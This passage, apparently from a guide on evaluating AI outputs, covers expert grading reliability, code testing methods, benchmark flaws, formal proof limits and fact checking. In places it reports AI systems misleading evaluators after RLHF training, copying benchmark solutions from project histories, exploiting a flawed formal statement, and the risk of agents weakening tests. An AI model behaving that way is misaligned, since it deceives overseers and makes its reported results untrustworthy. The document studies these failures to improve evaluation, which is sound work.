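For 100 outputs the standard error is 0.11, so the 95% range for a kappa of 0.53 runs from about 0.31 to 0.75. A rise to 0.60 after a revision could easily be due to chance.

The experts should next go through their disagreements one at a time. Some are slips, which they can correct. If one expert lacked a fact, the team adds it to the context that every grader gets. If the experts read a criterion differently, they rewrite it and attach an example. They then grade a new sample, because they would remember what they had agreed about the old one. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion shows which ones still need work.

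Unusually harsh or lenient graders may explain little of the disagreement between experts. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, since an answer that half the doctors accept is one they disagree about. Most of the variation was specific to particular cases, and some of it may be chance, since the same doctor might grade the same answer differently on another day.

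Rewording will not resolve every disagreement. One manager may want generous refunds while the other wants to protect the shop's margins, and maintainers of a software project may disagree about which changes belong in it. Someone with the authority to choose has to settle such disagreements. If nobody can, the team should keep both labels and report results on contested outputs separately, since a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

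### When grading changes the criteria

Shankar and colleagues found that people can't fully follow the usual advice to write the criteria before grading. Their nine participants used a tool that suggested criteria and then looked for automated checks that matched the participants' grades. The task was to extract names of things from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

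Participants changed their criteria in two ways. They added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice rejected outputs that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

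Nine people working on one task can't show how common drift is, and some drift is an improvement, such as adding a failure to the list that nobody had imagined. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have been adjusting the standard to what the model could do. A team can guard against this by asking whether the people who will use the output would accept the looser rule.

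Zhang and colleagues' study is a later and larger test of whether standards stay the same. The two sets of ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. The researchers who rated the ideas continued to give about the same importance to originality, feasibility and other qualities. Individual ratings therefore changed a lot, but there was little sign that people's priorities had changed, which supports only part of what Shankar and colleagues described. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the evaluators' grading also drifted over three rounds, and they tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions.

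Unstable ratings can make a system appear to improve. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI idea generator to fit the first set of ratings. The new ideas seemed better at first, but the gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for changes in each person's rating of the repeated idea. A team that compares this month's expert scores with last month's could make the same mistake.

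To check whether graders' standards have changed, a team can mix a few previously graded outputs into each new batch without telling the graders which they are. Since those outputs are the same as before, any change in their verdicts comes from the graders rather than the system. The team should also date each version of the criteria, regrade the affected outputs after a revision, and test the final version on outputs that nobody looked at while writing it.

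### How often experts are wrong

Two managers who misremember the refund policy in the same way can agree on every verdict, giving a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. To measure experts' accuracy, someone has to test them on outputs whose correct verdict is already known.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory to judge whether individual claims in AI-written reports were supported by the scientific literature. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published, AI systems wrote long reports in response, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about judging. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made most of these by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.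 The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so rejecting all of them would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims, and probably more.

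Huang and colleagues then tried a method they call *audit-then-score*. An AI agent checks the same claims and must give evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. The specialist compares this evidence with the reasoning behind the label, and changes the label only if the agent has the stronger case. The agent gets its score only after these corrections. The specialists did three rounds, with a stronger agent each time.

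| Round | Hidden claims right | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists judged the agent's answers rather than just copying them. In the first audit, the agent was right on 73% of the hidden claims and the specialists ended up right on 80%. Specialists who had been wrong switched to the right answer four times in five when the agent had it, and those who had been right kept their answer about five times in six when the agent was wrong. But the audit corrected none of the 11% of claims that both the specialist and the agent got wrong, because an audit of disagreements can't find mistakes they share.

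The rise to 90.9% combines the effects of checking the same claims a second, third and fourth time and of having better evidence from stronger agents, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Reviewing an AI's verdict doesn't always work this well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They caught only 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct judgment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). Perhaps a factual claim, where an expert can compare two sets of evidence, is easier to audit than a judgment about teaching.

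Well-written wrong answers are a particular problem. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 two-choice reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser, which in most conditions was an AI system told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, an AI adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%.

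The participants weren't experts grading work in their own field. The first two experiments used psychology students, the questions were hard enough that people got only about half right, and the AI was trying to persuade them. But experts who grade outputs long before the outcomes are known also work without feedback. Grading some outputs with known answers can give them feedback, as long as they are told how they did. Discussions with the AI also changed more minds than just seeing its answer, so it seems wise for graders to check the evidence themselves rather than ask the system to defend its output.

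Training AI systems to win human approval can make their mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained this way. People also use poor shortcuts to judge answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators favoured long answers with many references, even when the references were of doubtful quality.

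### What knowing the problem adds

Some judgments need more than general expertise in the field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both scores were clear rejections.

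The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Both original authors praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but they objected mainly to the reasoning. After trying a handful of signals without success, one agent concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had tested personality traits that seemed hand-picked.

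AI reviewers had raised many of these objections while the agents were working, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and added caveats to the papers when they needed to start again. The original authors could tell which faults were fatal. A rubric can preserve some of that knowledge if someone who has it decides which criteria are compulsory. At the shop, this might be the person who handles complaints when refunds go wrong.

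Ordinary expert review is much less consistent than this might suggest. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Reviewers who have spent months on a question have far more information on which to base their judgment.

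They may also prefer their own approach to it, and in this study they knew that AI had written the papers. Two papers can't show how often agents fail at research, and stronger models have come out since. The two papers also can't show whether the AI reviewers are any good, because both deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### How many labels to buy, and for which outputs

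Expert labels take a lot of time. Singh and colleagues' 200 tasks took three to eight hours each, or 600 to 1,600 hours in total, and Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours for 944 claims. User ratings take much less time to collect, but they arrive only after release.

The number of labels a team needs depends on what it wants to measure. For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ random labels, the 95% margin of error is about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If experts accept 80% of outputs, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 labels and 4 with 400.

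Measuring a check's specificity takes more labels because only the wrong outputs count. If 20% of outputs are wrong, labeling 100 random outputs will yield about 20 wrong ones. A measured specificity of 80% would be uncertain by about 18 points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 8 points takes about 100 wrong outputs, which means labeling about 500 random outputs.

The team also has to choose between labelling more outputs and getting more labels for each. Suppose that outputs vary in quality with variance $\sigma_o^2$, graders add independent errors with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and the team can afford $B$ labels, with $k$ on each output. The variance of the estimated average quality is

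$$\frac{k\,\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_g^2}{B}$$

This is smallest when $k$ is 1, so it is best to label many outputs once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice each.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, found that for some data and measures, fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each gave more reproducible comparisons between models. The formula above is for an average, and extra ratings help more when the result depends on how opinion divides over each item, as with offensive language. Graders' errors also aren't fully independent, since each person has habits. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these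 habits, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another.

A refund reply with written pass or fail criteria is closer to the first situation. The shop could have two experts label the same 100 drafts to measure their agreement, then pay for one label on each of most of the remaining drafts. For any outputs that will serve as ground truth for testing other checks, it should pay two experts to label each one and a third to settle disagreements.

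A team can learn its error rates only if experts label a random sample of outputs, including some that the existing checks rejected. The remaining labels are most useful where a mistake would be serious or where checks disagree. Huang and colleagues chose important and risky claims for their specialists. They also calculated that auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round would have reached 89.5% by the end, close to the 90.9% reached by auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter would have reached only 76.2%.

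Simple features of the text are a poor guide to which outputs need an expert. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement between doctors from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that doctors disagreed on and one that they agreed on, their model would identify the disputed case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If experts label some kinds of output at a higher rate than others, the team has to correct for that when it calculates error rates. Suppose that two checks disagree about 100 of 1,000 drafts. Experts label all 100 and find 40 wrong. They also label a random 90 of the other 900 and find 9 wrong, so about 90 of the 900 are probably wrong. The estimated error rate is 130 in 1,000, or 13%. Counting all 190 labels equally would give 49 in 190, or 26%.

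## Checking code by running it and by proof

Experts can't label every code change, but a computer can run most of them. A software test gives a program an input, runs it and compares the result with the right one. The part of the test that determines the right result is called the *test oracle*. An oracle is easy to supply for a simple sum, but for most real programs nobody knows the right results in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

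Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what a tester would point to if a colleague challenged a verdict. It might be a written specification, another implementation, an earlier version of the program or a person's judgment. If the tester derived the expected results from the current code, the test can catch later changes in behaviour but not a bug that was already there. When a language model writes a test, the expected result may come from a specification or only from what the model picked up in training, and the two tests can look identical. In just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the verdict rested on no specification at all. (They are arguing about how well people can defend a verdict. They didn't measure whether tests with better backing make fewer mistakes.)

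### One small function, tested five ways

Here is one way to write Huyen's function for the greatest common divisor, using Euclid's method.

```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

At each step the function replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second. It stops when the remainder is zero. Starting from 15 and 20, it goes through 20 and 15, then 15 and 5, then 5 and 0, and returns 5.

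*Example tests* compare the function's output with answers someone has worked out. Suppose there are two tests, one checking that the function returns 5 for 15 and 20, and the other that it returns 6 for 12 and 18. The function passes both. The oracle is very reliable, but it covers only two pairs of numbers.

A *property-based test* runs code on many random inputs and checks each output against a rule that every right answer must obey. If the code finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, its answer must divide both exactly. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any particular pair, but an incomplete rule can let wrong code pass, such as a function that always returns 1.

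*Metamorphic tests* compare one run with another. Swapping the two numbers should leave the answer unchanged, and tripling both should triple it. The function that always returns 1 fails the tripling test, but a function that returns the smaller of the two numbers passes both tests. Metamorphic tests are most useful when nobody can work out the right answer. For example, closing a road should never make a route planner's quickest journey take less time.

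Swapping the numbers also exposes a bug. The function returns −2 for 4 and −6, but 2 for −6 and 4. By convention the greatest common divisor is positive, so the first answer is wrong. The function returns a negative number whenever the second number is negative.

*Differential testing* runs the function and a second implementation, such as the one built into Python, on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one implementation is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Agreement is better evidence of correctness when the implementations are more independent. Mughal and Bilal consider an independently developed reference the strongest comparison and several versions by the same model the weakest.

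Finally, *mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. Someone plants small faults in the program, and each faulty version is called a *mutant*. A mutant is *killed* if at least one test fails on it, and otherwise it survives. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed (*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, 2026). The table shows how the tests above would do on three planted faults and the existing bug, with random inputs that include negative numbers. The first planted fault changes the loop's condition from `b != 0` to `b > 1`, so the loop sometimes stops too early.

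| Faulty version | Two examples | Answer divides both | Swap and triple | Python's own function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops too early | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Always returns 1 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Returns the smaller number | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Negative answers (real bug) | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The two example tests kill two of the three mutants, for a score of 67%. For positive numbers, the surviving mutant returns a wrong answer only when the two inputs have no common factor above 1, and the inputs in both examples have one. Adding a test with 7 and 9, for which the mutant returns 2, raises the score to 100%. The tests still miss the real bug because none of the mutants has a fault like it.

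A mutation score estimates the tests' specificity, using planted faults in place of real wrong outputs. A more common measure is *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Either of the two examples alone runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100% even though the tests miss two of the four faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that coverage doesn't correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness once the number of tests is fixed, while detecting mutants does correlate with detecting real faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the two measures for tests that models wrote from bug-free code, but a team that needs tests doesn't yet know whether its code is bug-free.

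AI makes it easier to look for such gaps. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave a model a programming problem, its correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a wrong version that would still pass. The model succeeded in 87.7% and 79.1% of cases on two widely used sets of short problems, and a larger set of tests confirmed that the new versions were wrong. A team can add a test to catch each wrong version it finds.

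### How much random testing is enough

If a bug affects a share $q$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a bug affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. It takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the bug. For a bug that affects one input in a million, the same chance requires about three million tests. A program that has passed $n$ random tests fails on less than about $3/n$ of inputs, with 95% confidence, so passing 100 tests only rules out failure rates above about 3%.

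The formula assumes that the tests draw their inputs in the same way as the program's users do. If the random generator produces only positive numbers, the tests will never find the bug with negative ones. Testers therefore also choose awkward inputs, such as zero, an empty list or the largest number allowed. Repeating the same test adds no information for a function like this one, but repeated trials do matter for an AI system that may answer differently each time.

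### When one model writes both the code and the tests

If an AI system misunderstands a task, its tests can repeat the misunderstanding, so the wrong code passes them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study used wrong solutions that the models had written to short Python problems, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. A test counted as catching a faulty program if it failed on that program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in a fresh session, from the task description alone, caught 25% of the faulty programs, while tests written in a session that already contained the faulty code caught 14%.

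Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so the difference didn't show up in coverage. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't remove the problem when they could see the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to verify them, but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Giving the models the description along with the code barely helped either, so they were apparently relying on the code to decide what the correct behavior was. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that only 2.98% of the tests models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

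Even 25% is low. In a fresh session the model can't see the faulty code, but if it misread the description once, it may well misread it again. These were also small or fairly old models, so stronger ones might do better.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models write a complete set of tests for each of 165 real applications, given a detailed specification but no code. The researchers planted an average of 74 faults per application, each of which broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught the most faults, at 55.5%. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four models' caught less than 40%. Yet when the same models wrote the applications from the same specifications, Opus 5's programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests and Astra's passed 92.7%. So both models understood the specifications fairly well but didn't write thorough tests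 for them.

The models often tested a feature only in its simplest form. One program had to search several files, and a planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search on a single file, so it missed the fault. Other tests checked the output too loosely. Opus 5 asked a program for a script in a particular language but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a script in the wrong language passed. Combining tests from different models helped only a little. The tests of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone by the same count.

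The planted faults were probably harder to catch than typical bugs, since the researchers favoured faults that only one reference test could detect. But the specifications were much more detailed than those most teams have. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from that documentation instead of the specifications.

Weak tests can also make code worse if a model revises its work to pass them. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the model Qwen-3.5-35B fixed 61.2% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark without extra tests, 57.3% with tests it had written itself and 65.3% with tests by GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its success rate from 81.5% to 85.7%, and the benchmark's original tests raised it to 89.7%. A strong model's tests therefore help, but they don't replace tests from someone who knows what the program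 should do.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and a solution must pass the projects' own tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that 93 developers helped select the 500 tasks, and that three of them reviewed each task. A pass on this benchmark should therefore be better evidence than a pass on tests that a model wrote for itself. METR's maintainer study, from March 2026, examined how strong that evidence is.

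METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed each one as they would in real life, without knowing where it came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

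METR treated this 68% as the highest rate to expect from such a review and divided the AI systems' merge rates by it. A system whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed:

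- The code was poor in quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- It broke other parts of the program.
- It didn't properly solve the problem in the report.

Tests of behaviour can't be expected to detect the first of these, but the other two are faults in behaviour that the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more solutions that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but maintainers also found more that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

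The maintainers turned down a third of the human work, so METR checked whether they were simply being too strict. It also counted a pull request as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions reached roughly that standard, but the AI systems' scores were still only about half as high as their test results.

Besides using older models that couldn't revise their work, the study has several other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, although METR told them that an automated grader had passed the code. They may have recognised some of the human solutions, which would have raised the 68% and made the AI systems look worse. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. Newer models may well write code that maintainers like better, but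 we couldn't tell from a test score alone. Even a merge is only an early signal of how the code will turn out.

### When the tests are at fault

Tests can also reject good code. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it now labels "flawed", because solutions are graded with the original ones. A model that sensibly renamed a method and updated the tests to match would fail.

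In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended moving to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks and withdraws the recommendation.

An automated filter first examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers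 judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The tasks had four kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict and required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. Other instructions were misleading or contradicted the tests. These three faults mostly make correct work fail. The fourth fault was that some tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass.

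The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. The agents may have noticed fewer weak tests because a missing test, unlike one that is too strict, produces no failure to investigate.

The best score was 80.3% even though roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, so some models must have passed broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, as could models having seen the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

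The 30% may be too low, because OpenAI looked closely only at tasks the filter had flagged. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Some of these tests required the exact class names the original developer had chosen. This range is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

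OpenAI says many of the faults arose because developers wrote the tests to check one particular solution, often after a long discussion that the AI system never sees. Any team that grades AI code with tests from its own past changes could have the same problem. The team can find some of the overly strict tests by reading a sample of failures before blaming the model, and some of the weak ones by adding bugs to the code to see whether the tests catch them.

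### Checking code without running it

*Static analysis* tools examine code without running it. A type checker, for example, can find a place where a program passes text to a function that needs a number, even if no test ever reaches that line. These tools are good at finding mistakes like the undefined variable in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that lasted 42 days. They are quick and can cover the whole program, but they look only for kinds of fault that somebody has described in advance. A type checker would accept a function that wrongly returned 2 for 7 and 9, because 2 is a number. No tool can answer every question about what every program will do, so static analysis always misses some faults, raises some false alarms or leaves some cases undecided.

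A *formal proof* can establish that a program behaves correctly on every input. For a function that computes the greatest common divisor, the theorem could be that for all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$, the function's answer is positive, divides both, and is divisible by every number that divides both. A person or an AI system then writes a proof in the language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. If every step passes, the function is correct for all positive inputs.

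The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. If an AI system makes a thousand failed attempts, a sound kernel will reject them all. Proof checking therefore comes closer than any other check to perfect specificity, provided the kernel has no bugs.

A fault in Lean's kernel came to light in July 2026. Lean (2026) describes how it let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Someone had used it to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. The exploit worked only by sending definitions directly to the kernel, and the ordinary route would have caught the error.

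A second, independently written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Two independent checkers are better than one, but both can still fail if someone deliberately looks for weaknesses. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

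### Proving the wrong thing

Much more often, the proof is valid but proves something other than what people wanted. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the *claim*, which is what a person means, from the *artefact*, which is the formal statement or code that a tool checks. No proof checker can determine whether the artefact matches the claim.

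The small function illustrates this gap. If the theorem required only that the answer divide both numbers, a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The fuller theorem above covers only positive numbers, so someone could prove it for the original function without discovering the bug with negative ones. In both cases the mistake is in the specification. Eigner and colleagues point out that statistical software has the same limitation, since it can carry out a test correctly on different data from what the researcher describes.

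In 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. The theorem suits proof checking because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A mathematician still has to check that the Lean version matches this statement, but that takes only a few minutes and doesn't require reading the enormous proof.

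Even short statements can be formalized incorrectly, however. The company Harmonic's AI system found a trivial proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by exploiting an error in the formal version, as the mathematician John Carlos Baez notes. Eigner and colleagues point out that a formal statement still compiles if someone misreads "odd" as "prime" when writing it. They also mention a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mostly on other AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements.

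A correct formal theorem also doesn't prove that the accompanying written argument is right. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two differ. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers who rely on an intermediate result in the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

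Bastounis and colleagues explain the differences by how the AI system works. It keeps revising the Lean version until Lean accepts it, and the result need not follow the written argument. They demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. The Lean proof establishes that the statement is true, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the original proof was correct.

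They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result is about all possible texts, and a person can still compare one particular theorem with its formal version, but the number of theorems now makes this difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and according to Eigner and colleagues only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

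Formalising an argument sometimes exposes a gap in it. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes how a verification system from the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann had stated in a 1976 theorem but never proved. The economist Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times.

### How far verified software has come

Few programs have a specification as short as Fermat's theorem, but some useful ones come close. Ten AI agents built a file-compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. (On its own, this would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so it matters what else the agents proved.)

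*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break the verified library. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made over 105 million attempts in about 19 hours. The agent also used static analysis and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

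It did find two bugs outside the proofs. A 156-byte file could crash the program if it listed a false, enormous size for its contents. No theorems covered the code that reads this size. The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and could make a program write past the end of its memory. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

An older verified program, the compiler CompCert, had a similar record. Researchers tested it heavily and found bugs in an unverified part but none in its verified optimisation steps. Proof seems to work very well on the code it covers. So far the best candidates are components whose job is stable and can be stated exactly, such as compressing a file. Writing down everything that counts as correct for an online shop's refund page might be harder than writing the page.

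### An order of checks for a real change

Suppose an AI agent changes the online shop's code so that customers can get a refund for part of an order. It makes sense to first settle what the code should do, then run the quick checks, and run the slow ones only on code that passes.

1. Before looking at the code, the person responsible for refunds describes what it should do and works out a few examples by hand. They should include awkward cases, such as a discount on the whole order or an item that the shop has already refunded.
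2. Someone turns the description into tests. This can be a person or a model, ideally a different model from the one that wrote the code, in a session that doesn't contain it. The tests for the new feature should fail on the old version of the program. If one passes, it isn't testing the change.
3. The team builds the program and runs the type checker and other static analysis. This usually takes seconds or minutes.
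4. The existing tests come next, once someone has confirmed that the agent didn't weaken or delete any. If one fails, a developer should find out whether the code is wrong or the test is too strict.
5. The team runs the new tests, together with property-based and metamorphic ones on random orders. Refunds should never add up to more than the customer paid. Refunding two items separately should give the same total as refunding them together, which is a good way to find rounding errors. For orders without a partial refund, the old and new versions should produce identical results.
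6. A tool plants faults in the changed lines. Each surviving fault is either harmless or a reason to add a test.
7. If a mistake would be very expensive and the rule is short, the team can try to prove it. The limit on total refunds is a reasonable candidate. The person responsible for refunds should confirm that the theorem, put into plain words, is the rule they meant. The code that talks to the payment company will still need ordinary tests.
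8. A maintainer reads the change, perhaps after an AI reviewer has gone through it. By now the maintainer can spend less time looking for wrong totals and more on whether the change solves the customers' problem, fits the rest of the program and will make sense to the next person who has to edit it.

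## Checking factual answers and forecasts

People can test a program by running it, but they have to compare a factual answer with evidence, and the evidence that would settle a forecast doesn't exist yet. They can still check answers and forecasts before acting on them, although these checks are usually weaker than a good set of tests for code.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the online shop's manager asks an AI system how a new courier is doing and gets this reply: "Since the shop changed courier in April, late deliveries have fallen by 20%, from 15% of orders to 12%, according to the operations report."

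The checker first splits the reply into claims that could each be right or wrong separately. The reply states that the shop changed courier in April, that 15% of orders were late before then, that 12% have been late since, and that this is a fall of 20%. It also implies that the new courier caused the improvement. Implied claims are easy to overlook, and the manager's decision may depend on this one.

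The next step is to find evidence for each claim. The checker should open the operations report itself, because a citation can point to a document that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the figure. It also helps to look for evidence that the AI system didn't cite, such as customers' complaints, since the system may have cited the one source that supports its answer.

The checker then decides whether the evidence supports each claim. FEVER and FEVEROUS, two public datasets of claims used in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), have three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. If the report dates the change to May, it refutes the first claim, and someone should correct the date. If the report lists late deliveries but not the reasons for them, there isn't enough information for the claim about the cause, so the checker has to find another source or remove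 the claim.

Figures need recomputing even when they match the source. The share of orders that were late fell from 15% to 12%, which is a drop of 3 percentage points, or 20%. But if monthly orders grew from 1,000 to 1,500 over the same period, the number of late deliveries rose by 20%, from 150 to 180. The reply's wording could refer to either the share or the number.

Finally, the checker looks for what the answer leaves out. Perhaps the report counts only parcels that arrived, and the new courier loses three times as many. The manager would then get the wrong impression even if every claim in the reply were correct. Checking claims one at a time can't reveal this, because the reply makes no claim about lost parcels. Before reading the reply, the checker can list what a good answer should cover, then compare the reply with that list.

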